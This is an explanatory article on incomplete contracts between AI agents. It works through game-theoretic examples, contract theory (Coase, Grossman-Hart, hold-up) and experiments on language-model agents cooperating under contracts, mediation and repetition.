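# Incomplete contracts between AI agents: why written agreements can fail to secure full cooperation

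## What is an incomplete contract, and why would AI agents need contracts?

An incomplete contract is an agreement that does not specify the right action or payment for every situation that matters. Lawyers have long known that real contracts are incomplete, but economists took up the subject later. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) dates his own work on it to the summer of 1983, when he and Sanford Grossman asked why one firm would ever buy another instead of signing a contract with it. The theory they started has a new use now that companies have begun to let AI agents (programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision) make deals with one another.

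*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) introduces its work on the limits of contracts between AI agents with the example of two firms whose agents build a piece of software together. Each agent can contribute, or it can free-ride by leaving the work to the other and using the result. Suppose each firm gains 12 if both agents contribute and nothing if neither does. If only one contributes, its firm bears the whole cost and loses 6, while the free-rider's firm gains 18. The table lists firm A's payoff first.

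| | Agent B contributes | Agent B free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A contributes | 12, 12 | −6, 18 |
| Agent A free-rides | 18, −6 | 0, 0 |

Agent A gets 6 more by free-riding, whatever B does. If B contributes, A gets 18 instead of 12, and if B free-rides, A gets 0 instead of −6. Free-riding is therefore a dominant choice, one that is better whatever the other agent does. B faces the same payoffs, so both free-ride and both firms get nothing. This result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. It is also the worst of the four results for the two firms taken together. Their welfare, the sum of their payoffs, is 0, compared with 12 when only one agent contributes and 24 when both do. The result with 24 is the first best, meaning the outcome with the highest welfare in the given circumstances. Game theorists call this kind of situation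 a social dilemma, because all do better if all cooperate, yet each can be tempted to defect.

The firms could sign a contract before work starts that fines whoever free-rides. An enforcer would collect the fine, such as a court or a program that holds a deposit from each side. If the other firm contributes, a fine of 8 cuts the free-rider's payoff from 18 to 10, which is less than the 12 from contributing. If the other firm free-rides, the fine cuts the payoff from 0 to −8, which is less than the −6 from contributing. Any fine above 6 works, because free-riding gains a firm 6 in either case. The threshold is the same if the fine goes to the other firm instead of the enforcer. Contributing is now the dominant choice, so welfare is 24 and neither firm pays a fine.

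Economists call a contract like this a mechanism, meaning any set of rules added to a game to change what the players choose. Huang and colleagues use the word broadly to include bonuses, restrictions on what an agent may do, and even recommendations and soft norms.

### What the fine does not reach

The fine works because all that matters is whether the agents contribute, and the enforcer can check that. Suppose instead that an agent can contribute carefully or carelessly. Carelessness saves its own firm 2, say in testing and computing time, and costs the other firm 4 in later repairs. The enforcer sees only that the files arrived. If both agents were careful, each firm would still earn 12. But each agent gains its firm 2 by being careless, whatever the other does, so both are careless. Each firm then gets 12 + 2 − 4 = 10, and welfare falls from 24 to 20. Raising the fine from 8 to 1,000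 would change nothing, because both agents contribute and neither is fined. In Huang and colleagues' version of the example, a contract likewise rules out open defection, and self-interested agents then settle on a second-best level of effort.

The other firm's agent may well notice the carelessness, since it can read the code and find missing tests or thin error handling. It is harder to prove to a judge that the cause was poor effort and not a hard problem. Economists call a fact observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to whoever enforces the contract. Rubinstein and Wolinsky, writing in 1992, believed that Grossman and Hart had first drawn this distinction in 1986. It matters because an enforcer can tie a payment only to something verifiable. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper to the prize that Hart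 shared with Bengt Holmström, describes three obstacles. An action may be hidden. If the parties can see it, they may still be unable to describe it fully in advance. If they can do both, a court may still be unable to establish what happened.

The firms could tie payment to a measure that tends to reflect careful work, such as the number of faults users report in the first month. That helps, but such measures also depend on luck, and a careful agent may lose money because of a fault in somebody else's code.

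Both firms can foresee the problem of hidden effort, but they may not foresee other problems. Suppose that in the third week a security hole turns up in a software library both agents rely on. It would be best for the two firms together if agent A stopped writing features and replaced the library, but the contract defines contributing as delivering features on schedule. Agent A must either pay 8 for replacing the library or keep building on the insecure one.

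Economists use the word "state" for a full description of the circumstances in which the agents act. The first best is for both agents to write features if the library is sound, but for one of them to repair it if it is broken. If the contract's wording doesn't distinguish these states, or the enforcer can't tell which one has occurred, the same rule must apply in both, and it will be wrong in at least one. Huang and colleagues build their formal model on this constraint and prove that, given certain assumptions, self-interested agents fall short of the first best under every available mechanism.

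### Complete, incomplete and merely short

A complete contract, as Hart defines it, covers everything that can happen. Schmidt's *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* (2017) adds that a party that departs from the prescribed behaviour pays a penalty high enough to make everybody keep to the terms. This penalty works like the earlier fine of 8, except that a complete contract has a clause for every possible state.

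Researchers disagree about whether hidden effort makes a contract incomplete. For Hart, a contract can be complete even when one side cannot see some actions, as long as the parties anticipated every circumstance that arises. Schmidt similarly distinguishes unobservable actions from actions or states that nobody can describe and verify to a court. Huang and colleagues do not make this distinction, and hidden effort is their leading example of something a contract cannot cover. Their wider usage seems better for asking how much cooperation a contract secures, because the firm that receives careless code loses 4 whether or not the contract is called incomplete.

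Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, a survey of the field, complained that the literature had no clear definition of an incomplete contract. He observed that, in practice, modellers called a contract incomplete when they had limited the permitted contracts by an ad hoc assumption. He also pointed out that a simple contract need not be incomplete. If it brings about the feasible outcome that the parties want, it is only "apparently incomplete". The fine in the first version of the software example is such a contract. It has one clause and leaves out almost everything about the project, but the firms lose nothing from these omissions as long as contributing is all that matters.

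### Three causes of gaps

Some gaps exist because nobody foresaw a circumstance or could have described it. In Hart's example, a company builds a power plant next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for its coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and it is hard to say in advance which will matter. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to deliver it.

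Tirole argues that failing to foresee something is not quite the same as failing to describe it. A company that hires a research laboratory cannot describe the invention it hopes for, because the research has yet to discover it. But the company can still know roughly what a successful invention would be worth, and Tirole shows that parties can sometimes write a workable contract based on that value alone. He therefore thought "unforeseen contingencies" a poor foundation for models that otherwise assume the parties calculate perfectly. His objection is strong against those models but weaker in the case of the coal contract, unless the plant's owners could have put a value in advance on a problem they had not thought of.

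Other gaps concern facts that everyone involved knows but no one can prove. The careless code is one example. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the quality of a new technology and its effect on the buyer's profit are often facts of this kind too. Tirole gives the example of patents. A government could instead reward inventors with a prize equal to the social value of their invention, and then let everybody use it cheaply. He suggests that patents survive partly because people do not trust a judge to set the prize, because the judge might be incompetent, not bother to find out the invention's value, or collude with one side.

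Finally, the parties may be able to foresee, describe and prove a circumstance and still leave it out, because the clause isn't worth the effort of writing and enforcing it. The possible circumstances may be too numerous to list, and a court has to understand each term and check the facts behind it. Tirole notes that governments hardly try to list them. The US State Department's mandate, for example, includes "promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United States" but doesn't list specific cases.

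AI affects these causes differently. A language model can draft another hundred clauses for almost nothing, which should reduce the gaps that come from the cost of writing. It doesn't make the clauses cheap to enforce, because somebody must still establish the facts in each case. Detailed logs of what an agent did could make some observable facts verifiable. Neither drafting nor logging helps much with the broken library if nobody thought of that possibility.

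### Why agents would need contracts

If one company owned both agents, it could do without the fine. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey written for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe that most people dislike work, whereas a designer can in principle give an AI agent a reward that leaves it no reason to shirk. The company would then not need to monitor its agents or enforce rules on them. This may not work in practice, because, as Hadfield and Koh stress, it is hard to know what a trained system is really pursuing.

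The argument also weakens between firms, because each firm chooses its own agent's aims. In the software example, a firm that sends an agent built always to contribute gets −6 whenever the other firm sends a free-rider. Hadfield and Koh discuss a parallel case in bargaining, where an owner gains by sending an agent that is less eager to agree. They warn of a race to the bottom in which both owners do this and destroy the gains from trade. An enforceable contract lets a firm cooperate without trusting how its partner built its agent. Some experimental evidence supports this idea. Hadfield and Koh cite 2022 work by Haupt and colleagues, in which agents trained by trial and error cooperated better once they could write formal contracts with each other.

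Much human business also relies on informal understandings, which economists call relational contracts. People keep to them because they want to go on dealing with each other, and shared norms fill in what the written terms leave out. Hadfield and Koh treat it as an open question whether AI agents can be brought to do the same. An agent started for a single transaction has no future business of its own to protect, though its owner may.

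A contract between agents differs from the instructions a person gives an agent, and either can fail without the other. *Project Deal*, an April 2026 experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, involved both. The company ran a week-long classified market for staff in its San Francisco office, with Claude agents acting for both buyers and sellers. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*, Claude first interviewed each participant about what they wanted to sell, the lowest price they would take, what they hoped to buy and how they wanted the agent to negotiate. The participants' answers served as instructions for the agents, which then made agreements with each other.

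In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to trade for one they would like. The agents traded well. Where the market fell short, the main cause was what they did not know about the people they acted for. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, where coin-tossing would give 50%. No improvement in the contracts between the agents would have mended that. (Hadfield and Koh go a step further and treat an AI's goals as themselves an incomplete contract, between the designer and the machine.)

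Instructions can look much like a contract. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, citing the *Financial Times*, reports in *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026) that Anthropic has explored having users supply a signed document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Such a document governs what the agent may do for its user, but does not by itself create any obligation to the agent it negotiates with.

### Where agents already make deals

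Outside the experiments, agents seem to be furthest along in purchasing. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, and that companies are still working out how much authority to give them. In June 2026 two companies, ClawBank and Shodai, announced that their agents had negotiated, signed and carried out a contract with no human involved, according to iProfesional's *Por primera vez, agentes de IA negociaron y firmaron un contrato* (2026). Осипов's *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку* (2026) reports that Russia's first cross-border deal between two AI agents, one from Russia and one from India, was announced at a Russian conference in November. Announcements of "firsts" are better evidence of what companies want than of how much business agents do. Agents are expected to do much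 more in future. Huang and colleagues foresee agents that negotiate service agreements, share out resources and maintain common codebases, and according to the *Financial Times*, AI companies are considering agents that haggle over prices, settle customer complaints and bargain for better pay.

All of this requires an enforcer and someone to hold liable. A fine of 8 won't deter an agent that has no money if nobody else is liable for it. People and firms have legal identities, which allow others to sue them, but Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents lack any comparable system of identity and registration. They discuss two ways to provide one. The law could require every agent that enters a contract to be registered to a person or firm that is liable for its actions. But legal systems seldom hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor control, and an agent told to make a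 million dollars may do many such things. Alternatively, the law could treat the agent somewhat like a corporation, able to sue and be sued, but the agent would then need its own assets for a court to seize. In July 2026 Delaware proposed a new type of corporate entity for autonomous AI agents, which PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes as potentially one of the first formal legal frameworks for this kind of commerce.

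## When can contracts secure full cooperation?

Suppose that every agent's owner is liable for its debts and a court can verify everything the agents do. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) gave a reason to expect the first best in such a world, using the example of a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farm and ruin part of the crop.

A herd of two steers destroys 3 tons of a farmer's crop a year, and a herd of three destroys 6. At $1 a ton, the third steer costs the farmer $3 a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3 on top of its other costs. If the law doesn't make him pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that money if he keeps it. Keeping the steer costs him $3 in both cases, so the law changes who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

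Bargaining can also lead to solutions that a rule about damages would not. Suppose a strip of land yields a crop worth $12 a year that costs $10 to grow, and a neighbouring rancher's cattle eat $3 of it. A farmer with a right to compensation still makes a $2 profit and keeps planting, although the farmer and the rancher together lose $1 a year. If the rancher instead pays the farmer between $2 and $3 a year to leave the strip bare, both are better off.

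Coase attached two conditions to this. The law must first settle who has which rights, or there is nothing to trade. Dealing must also cost nothing, an assumption he called "very unrealistic". People have to find a partner, negotiate, draw up the contract and check that the other side keeps to it, and if all this costs more than the deal would gain them, they make no deal. Coase wrote that the size of the payment would depend on how shrewd the two men were, but he did not specify who makes an offer or what happens after a refusal, details that turn out to matter a great deal.

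### One proposer, and everybody must agree

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) supplied such rules for AI agents that learn by trial and error. Their paper, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, is the work on formal contracts that Hadfield and Koh cite. It uses a Markov game, in which each agent chooses an action at every step, and the current state and the actions together determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state.

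Before play starts, one agent proposes a contract that lists a payment between the agents for each combination of state and actions. These payments sum to zero. The contract may also include a payment on signing. If all the other agents accept, the contract binds everyone. If any of them refuses, all the agents play the original game without it.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents have a rich enough range of contracts to choose from, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this larger game is socially optimal, or first best. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that stays an equilibrium after any history of play, even one the agents never expect to see. This rules out empty threats, so an agent can't hold out for better terms by threatening to refuse an offer that it would gain by accepting.

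The software example from the previous section shows how the proof works. Suppose agent A proposes the contract. It can include the fine of 8, payable to the other firm, which raises each firm's payoff from 0 to 12. If A also requires B's firm to pay A's firm 11 on signing, B's firm is left with 1. That is still better than 0, so B accepts, and A's firm gets 23. A can raise the signing payment towards 12 and take almost all of the gain.

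In general, let W be first-best welfare and v what B gets if it refuses. Suppose an equilibrium had lower welfare, w. B would never accept less than v, so A would get at most w − v. Now let A propose a different contract that prescribes the first-best action in every state, makes anyone who departs from it pay more than they could gain, and leaves B with v plus a small sum e. B does better by accepting, and A gets W − v − e. If A chooses e smaller than W − w, this is more than w − v, so the lower-welfare outcome can't be an equilibrium. With more agents, the proposer gives each of the others what they would get by refusing and keeps the rest.

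A selfish proposer therefore maximises everyone's combined payoff, because it keeps whatever exceeds a fixed amount owed to the others. But the split is very unequal. In the software example, the proposer's firm gets all 24 in equilibrium, so two firms that both knew this would care a good deal about whose agent went first.

### What the proof needs

The proof relies on the clause that penalizes every deviator. To apply that clause, the enforcer must observe the states and actions, or at least detect who deviated. If effort is hidden, as with the careless code, the enforcer cannot apply it.

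The available contracts must also include the one A wants. Rewarding the right action in every state can take many clauses. A game with 1,000 states and two agents with ten possible actions each has 100,000 combinations of state and actions, and under the theorem the contract can set a separate payment for each. Simple games need far fewer clauses, such as the single fine in the software project.

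The model also assumes that agents cannot break a contract once they have signed it, and that they can always pay what they owe. Payoffs must be transferable, so that a unit taken from one agent is worth a unit to another. Money between firms comes close to this, but other things may not. If an agent gives up an object that its owner is fond of, the recipient may gain less than the owner loses.

A must also know v, B's payoff after a refusal. If A underestimates v, it will make an offer that B turns down, and both lose. The proof requires v to be the same whichever offer B refuses. That holds if agents choose actions based only on the current state of the game, but it could fail if B responded to a greedy proposal by playing differently afterwards.

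Some of these conditions can be relaxed. The later journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), adds that when the range of contracts is limited, a richer range still leads to higher welfare, even if agents observe only part of the game. This does not guarantee the first best, since welfare can rise with every added contract and still fall short of it.

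Both versions also report tests of contracts on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in one-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared natural resource. An agent that has never played under a good contract plays badly under it at first, and so learns to reject it. The researchers' training method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, avoided this by having agents practise under many different contracts before they learned which ones to propose and accept. The agents did better as a group with contracts than without. These experiments are now of historical interest, because they used small agents that had to learn each game from scratch.

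### Contracts between language models

A language model can read the rules of a game and the text of a contract. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this ability to compare contracts with other mechanisms that can give selfish agents a reason to cooperate. One was repetition, where the same agents meet again. Another was reputation, where agents change partners but can look up what a new partner did before. A third was mediation, where agents can let a third party move for them, following a plan everyone knows in advance.

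The paper begins with a theorem that covers contracts, mediation, repetition and reputation. Take a game with a Nash equilibrium, and suppose that another set of actions would leave every player better off. With contracts or mediation, the game then has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with those better payoffs. The same is true of repetition, and of reputation with a full enough record of the past, if another round is likely enough. For contracts, the proof uses a payment rule under which anyone who plays their part in the better plan collects a sum M from each other player. If everybody does so, the payments cancel out. A player that departs from the plan gives up M from each of the others, so if M is large enough, keeping to the plan is always best. With two players and M = 8, this rule is the software contract in which the free-rider's fine goes to the other firm.

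The theorem shows that cooperation is an equilibrium, which is weaker than the result by Christoffersen and colleagues that cooperation is the only equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues point out that refusing the contract and defecting is still an equilibrium if everyone does it, since an agent that expects another to refuse loses nothing by refusing too. Only an experiment can show which equilibrium real models will reach.

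The researchers chose four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game with three players, a trust game between an investor and a business, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers are tempted to undercut each other's price. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Newer models have since overtaken all six. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and gave the actions neutral labels so that it couldn't recognise a famous game. They ran every line-up of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

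In the contract condition, every model in a game proposed a contract. The models then voted for any proposals they approved of, and each accepted or refused the winning one before play. The table gives the average scores, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population of users who gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

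| Device | Average score | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, long record | 0.227 | not measured |
| Reputation, short record | 0.321 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without any device, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Contracts recovered about 80% of the payoff lost to defection. The gap between 0.07 without a device and 0.80 with contracts is too large to be luck, but the lead over mediation is less solid because it comes almost entirely from the public goods game, where contracts score 0.88 and mediation 0.47. In the trust game, mediation and repetition did better than contracts. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B lowered mediation's score by often failing to hand over their move. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was best whatever the others did, but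 still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

The models were decent at drafting contracts, at least for simple games. In the public goods game, 94% of proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. The trust game was harder because its two players have different roles, and the success rate was 83% for Claude and between 50% and 67% for the other models. But one good draft is usually enough, since the models vote on the proposals and only the winning contract takes effect.

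The gains were uneven, much as the theory of a single proposer would suggest, though for a different reason. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138 and Claude only 0.557, on a scale where full cooperation scores 1. A score can exceed 1 because a contract can move payoffs from one player to another. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's results varied widely, so its exact average deserves little weight.

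In all these games, a contract could cover everything that mattered. Each player has two to four possible actions, payments can depend on what every player does, and the enforcer sees every action. No player can contribute carelessly, and nothing unexpected happens, such as a library breaking in the third week. The score of 0.80 therefore measures how well these models use a contract without gaps. The missing fifth must come from the models' own mistakes in drafting, accepting or playing, which would explain why it disappears once users drop the weaker models.

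### When each side makes its own offers

Even a contract without gaps can fail because of how the parties bargain. Jackson and Wilkie (*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, 2000; published in 2005) studied players who can make binding promises to each other before a game, of the form "if you do this, I will pay you that". A court can observe every action, and making promises costs nothing. Unlike in Christoffersen and colleagues' model, both players announce their promises at the same time, and a promise takes effect without the other player's consent.

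In their main example, two people, here called Ann and Ben, can each contribute to a public good. If both contribute, each gets 2. If only one does, the contributor loses 1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. Coase's reasoning suggests that they can solve the free-rider problem by promising each other payments. If Ben free-rides on Ann's contribution, he gains 2 and she loses 3, so it is worth it for her to promise to pay him 2 if he contributes. He can make her the same promise. With both promises, neither gains by free-riding, so both contributing is an equilibrium.

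But Ann can do better than make that promise. Suppose Ben has promised her 2 for contributing, and she promises him 1.1 for each contribution that either of them makes. The payoffs, with Ann's first, become:

| | Ben contributes | Ben free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| Ann contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Ann free-rides | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Ann now prefers to free-ride whatever Ben does. Ben can foresee this, so he contributes, because that gets him 0.1 and not contributing would get him 0. Ann's payoff rises from 2 to 2.9, but total welfare falls from 4 to 3. The efficient pair of promises was never an equilibrium, because each player has a reason to abandon it.

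Jackson and Wilkie turn this into a general test for games with two players. They define a player's solo payoff as the most it could secure if it alone could make promises. Ann's is 3, because she can pay Ben just over 1 to contribute alone and enjoy the 4 herself. An outcome can be stable only if each player gets at least its solo payoff. Otherwise, a player getting less could cancel the other's promises with offsetting ones and add the offer it likes best. Ann and Ben would need 3 each, or 6 in all, but they never have more than 4 to share. The only equilibria are therefore ones in which the players choose their promises at random, and these waste some of the possible welfare.

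The software example only just passes this test. Agent A could pay B slightly more than 6 to contribute alone and keep almost 12 of its own 18, so each firm's solo payoff is 12, the same as it earns when both contribute. Suppose each firm promises to pay the other 6 if it free-rides on the other's work. Neither can then gain by promising anything else, and both can contribute in equilibrium. If joint work earned each firm 11 instead of 12, full cooperation would fail the test. Cooperation fails with Ann and Ben's payoffs but not in every prisoner's dilemma, although Tewolde and colleagues sum up Jackson and Wilkie's result as a failure to achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

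Side payments can even do harm. Jackson and Wilkie describe a game that has an efficient equilibrium but loses it once the players can promise each other payments. Such inefficiency arises because each player tries to influence what the other does. Jackson and Wilkie stress that it does not come from the usual causes in contract theory, such as private information, unforeseen events or weak enforcement.

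The procedure for proposing contracts therefore matters as much as the range of contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues give an example in which their theorem also fails once two agents can make proposals. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds more efficiency, of a certain type, when two players alternate their offers than when they make them at the same time. Jackson and Wilkie's results are also closer to efficiency with three or more players. Where promises fail, they expect institutions to emerge that limit which promises count or let a third party bind both sides. A platform that hosts AI agents could, for example, let a payment take effect only after everyone it concerns has accepted it.

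## How do gaps in contracts waste value, according to economics?

Two firms whose contract has gaps can fill them later by bargaining once they know what has happened, and Coase's reasoning suggests that they will settle on whatever is best for them jointly. They may still lose value, because this bargaining comes too late for some choices. A firm may hold back an investment if it expects its partner to claim much of the return in later bargaining. Members of a team may also hold back effort that nobody else can see, because the team can't bargain over effort it can't observe.

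### A printing press with one customer

In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) used a printing press to explain the investment problem. The owner installs the press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying off its fixed cost takes another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even.

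Once the press is in place, the next-best customer at that site would pay only $3,500. If the publisher then says business is bad and offers $4,000, the owner does better to accept than to switch, although $4,000 doesn't cover the full cost. The publisher can take almost $2,000 a day from the owner this way. Without a second customer, the owner could lose up to $3,000 a day, because the only alternative would be to move the press elsewhere, where it would earn the equivalent of $1,000.

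The owner can also pressure the publisher to pay more than $5,500. The publisher loses a day's sales if it cannot print tonight, so the owner might invent breakdowns or high maintenance costs to justify a higher price. Such claims are hard to disprove in court. Even when the owner has clearly breached the contract, the publisher loses money while it waits for a ruling, and the threat of delay may be enough to make it pay.

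Money changing hands does not by itself reduce total welfare. The waste comes from what people do to protect themselves. Klein and colleagues expect publishers to pay for standby presses they would not otherwise need and to keep larger stocks, and press owners to avoid equipment that ties them to one customer. They use the argument to explain why newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers generally don't. Book publishers can wait for a printer in another city, so no press is tied to one publisher.

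### The investment that nobody makes

Economists call this problem hold-up. In its simplest form, one party invests too little because it expects the other to bargain for part of the return once the investment is made.

Suppose that firm A could spend 4 on adapting its software to firm B's systems, and that this would add 6 to the value of their trade. The investment is worth making, since it would leave the firms better off by 2 in total. But the firms can't describe in advance what the work will involve, and a court couldn't tell whether A had done it properly. They would therefore bargain over the extra 6 after A had spent 4. If they split it evenly, A would get 3, which is 1 less than it spent. A foresees this and doesn't invest, so the firms miss out on the net gain of 2.

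B would like to prevent this. Before A invests, B would promise to pay 5, because that would still leave B with 1. But once A has invested, A has already spent the 4, and B gains by offering only 3. So A has no reason to believe the promise unless a court can enforce it.

If both firms can make an investment of this kind, they face a prisoner's dilemma, which Bruttel and Eisenkopf (2017) describe as the simplest representation of hold-up. If both invest, each spends 4 and gets 3 from each of the two investments, for a net gain of 2. If only one invests, the investor loses 1 and the other firm gains 3. Each firm therefore does better by not investing, whatever the other does, and both end up with 0. The fine that solved the software dilemma can't work here because the enforcer can't verify who invested.

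Incentives to invest can improve if the partner cannot observe the investment, according to work by Tirole and by Faruk Gul that Bruttel and Eisenkopf cite. A partner that doesn't know whether A has spent the 4 also doesn't know how much it can demand.

### Who decides what the contract leaves open?

Klein and colleagues thought firms would often avoid hold-up by putting the press and the newspaper under one owner. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked why common ownership should help. If a newspaper buys its printer, the printer's former owner becomes an employee but is just as self-interested as before. And if mergers always reduced opportunism, it would be hard to explain what limits the size of firms.

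Grossman and Hart distinguish two kinds of rights. A contract can grant specific rights, such as the right to 10,000 copies of a book by a certain date. The owner of an asset holds what they call residual rights of control, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Suppose the book sells well and the contract does not mention a second print run. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print more. The second run will probably happen whoever the owner is, since both sides can gain from it, but a printer who owns the press can refuse until the publisher hands over a good part of the profit.

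In the software case, suppose A owns the code and data on which the adapted software runs. A could then earn 4 of the extra 6 from other customers. Only the remaining 2 depends on a deal with B, and A gets half of that. Its return is 4 + 1 = 5, which is more than the cost of 4, so A invests. Welfare rises by 2, and each firm gains 1. A doesn't have to sell to the other customers, as long as B knows it could.

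In general, if the parties split the gains from a deal evenly, the investor's return is half of what the investment adds to their joint value plus half of what it adds to the investor's payoff without a deal. Here that is 3 + 2. Grossman and Hart's model has the same structure, but lets managers choose how much to invest. Let B(a, deal) be a manager's benefit after investing an amount a, less the cost, if the firms agree on the best use of their assets. Let B(a, no deal) be the benefit if each owner uses its assets as it likes. In the first best, the last bit of investment adds nothing to B(a, deal):

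B′(a, deal) = 0

The prime means the change in benefit from investing slightly more. A self-interested manager instead invests until

½ B′(a, deal) + ½ B′(a, no deal) = 0

Half of the manager's incentive thus comes from what would happen if negotiations broke down, even though the firms in the model always reach an agreement. They also use their assets efficiently, given what they have invested, so all the waste comes from the investments.

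Ownership changes what each firm gets if they fail to reach a deal, so giving one firm a stronger incentive to invest can weaken the other's. Suppose B could also make an investment that costs 4 and adds 6, and that owning the same code and data would let B secure 4 of that 6 without A. If A owns them, A's return is 5 and B's is 3, so only A invests. If B owns them, only B invests. Either way, the firms lose the net gain of 2 from the investment that isn't made. If one investment is worth more than the other, the firm that can make it should be the owner. When both investments matter and each firm has its own assets, it may be best to keep ownership separate, so that both firms invest moderately. Grossman and Hart also show that if one firm hardly cares how the assets are used, giving control to the other comes close to the first best.

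An owner can even invest too much. For example, A might be able to spend 4 on something that adds only 3 to its trade with B but 6 to what it could earn without B. A's return is half of each gain, 1.5 + 3 = 4.5, so it invests to strengthen its bargaining position, although the two firms together lose 1.

Grossman and Hart tested the theory against American insurance, where the main asset is the list of clients. In some companies the salesperson owns the list and can take clients to a competitor, while in others the company owns it. Good service pays off for the salesperson later, through commissions on renewals. If the company owns the list, it can raise its prices and drive the clients away, which destroys those commissions. The theory therefore predicts that salespeople will own the list where renewals depend on their work. Salespeople who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums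 for property and casualty insurance, which comes up for renewal often, but only about 12% for life insurance, which people seldom switch. Within life insurance, salespeople were more likely to use companies that let them keep the list when they sold policies lasting a few years than when they sold whole-life policies.

The pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Howard Marvel had offered another explanation for part of it, that companies tie salespeople to themselves to protect what they spend on advertising. Grossman and Hart replied that this did not explain the difference between life and property insurance.

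Their model covers only the managers who run the firms. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extends it to employees and defines ownership as a single right, to exclude others from the asset. Its example is a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon who entertains on board. At a cost of 100, the chef can learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to the tycoon and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need both the skipper's and the tycoon's consent. An equal three-way split would give the chef 80, which is less than the cost, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is easy to replace, so only the chef and the tycoon split the 240. The chef gets 120 and learns the cuisine.

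Having the chef own the yacht would also work if the skipper had nothing to learn. But suppose the skipper could spend 100 learning to plan better routes, worth another 240 to the tycoon. If the chef owned the yacht, the skipper would get only 80 of that 240 and would not invest. The chef and skipper both invest only if the tycoon owns the yacht. This is true even though the tycoon invests nothing, because neither investment is worth anything without the tycoon. Hart and Moore add that it makes no sense for the chef to own the galley and the skipper the hull, since neither part is useful alone and a second owner would only add another person who could block their use.

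### Can a better contract prevent hold-up?

In Grossman and Hart's model, the parties can agree in advance only on who owns what, which Grossman and Hart call a very strong assumption. If the firms could also agree in advance on how to use their assets, the outcome would be first-best even though nobody could verify the investments. With nothing left to bargain over, each manager would keep the full return on their own investment.

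This works when the investment benefits the investor, for instance by lowering its costs, but not when the benefit goes to the partner. If an improvement makes A's software worth 6 more to B but A gets the same fixed price either way, A gains nothing by making it.

An option contract would get A to invest if B couldn't renegotiate the price. Suppose B has the right, but not the duty, to buy the software for 5 after seeing it. The software is worth 6 to B if A has invested and nothing if it hasn't. B would buy only the good version, so A could spend 4, receive 5 and gain 1. But if B can let the option lapse and propose a new price, A and B would again split the 6 evenly. A would then expect to receive 3, less than the 4 it would spend, so it wouldn't invest.

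Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, studied contracts that include a procedure for revising the terms of trade. They found that the parties' freedom to cancel the contract and write a new one severely limits what such a procedure can do. Göller (2019) considers contracts whose terms depend on what the parties report they know. Renegotiation does the most harm when it comes after the reports, but Göller shows that the parties can often still reach the first best if it comes before them. Theorists have also debated whether contracts retain any value when the environment is too complex for anyone to describe the right product in advance.

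Laboratory experiments suggest that the problem is real. Erlei and Ross list eleven earlier papers on hold-up experiments and report that most confirm underinvestment. The reasons may be less strategic than the theory implies. *Does the Fundamental Transformation Deter Trade?* tests whether people avoid deals that will leave them dependent on one partner. It traces the deterrent effect to a dislike of risk, and the effect appears even when the risk comes from chance instead of another person. Only about a quarter of the participants showed the additional deterrent effect the experiment was looking for.

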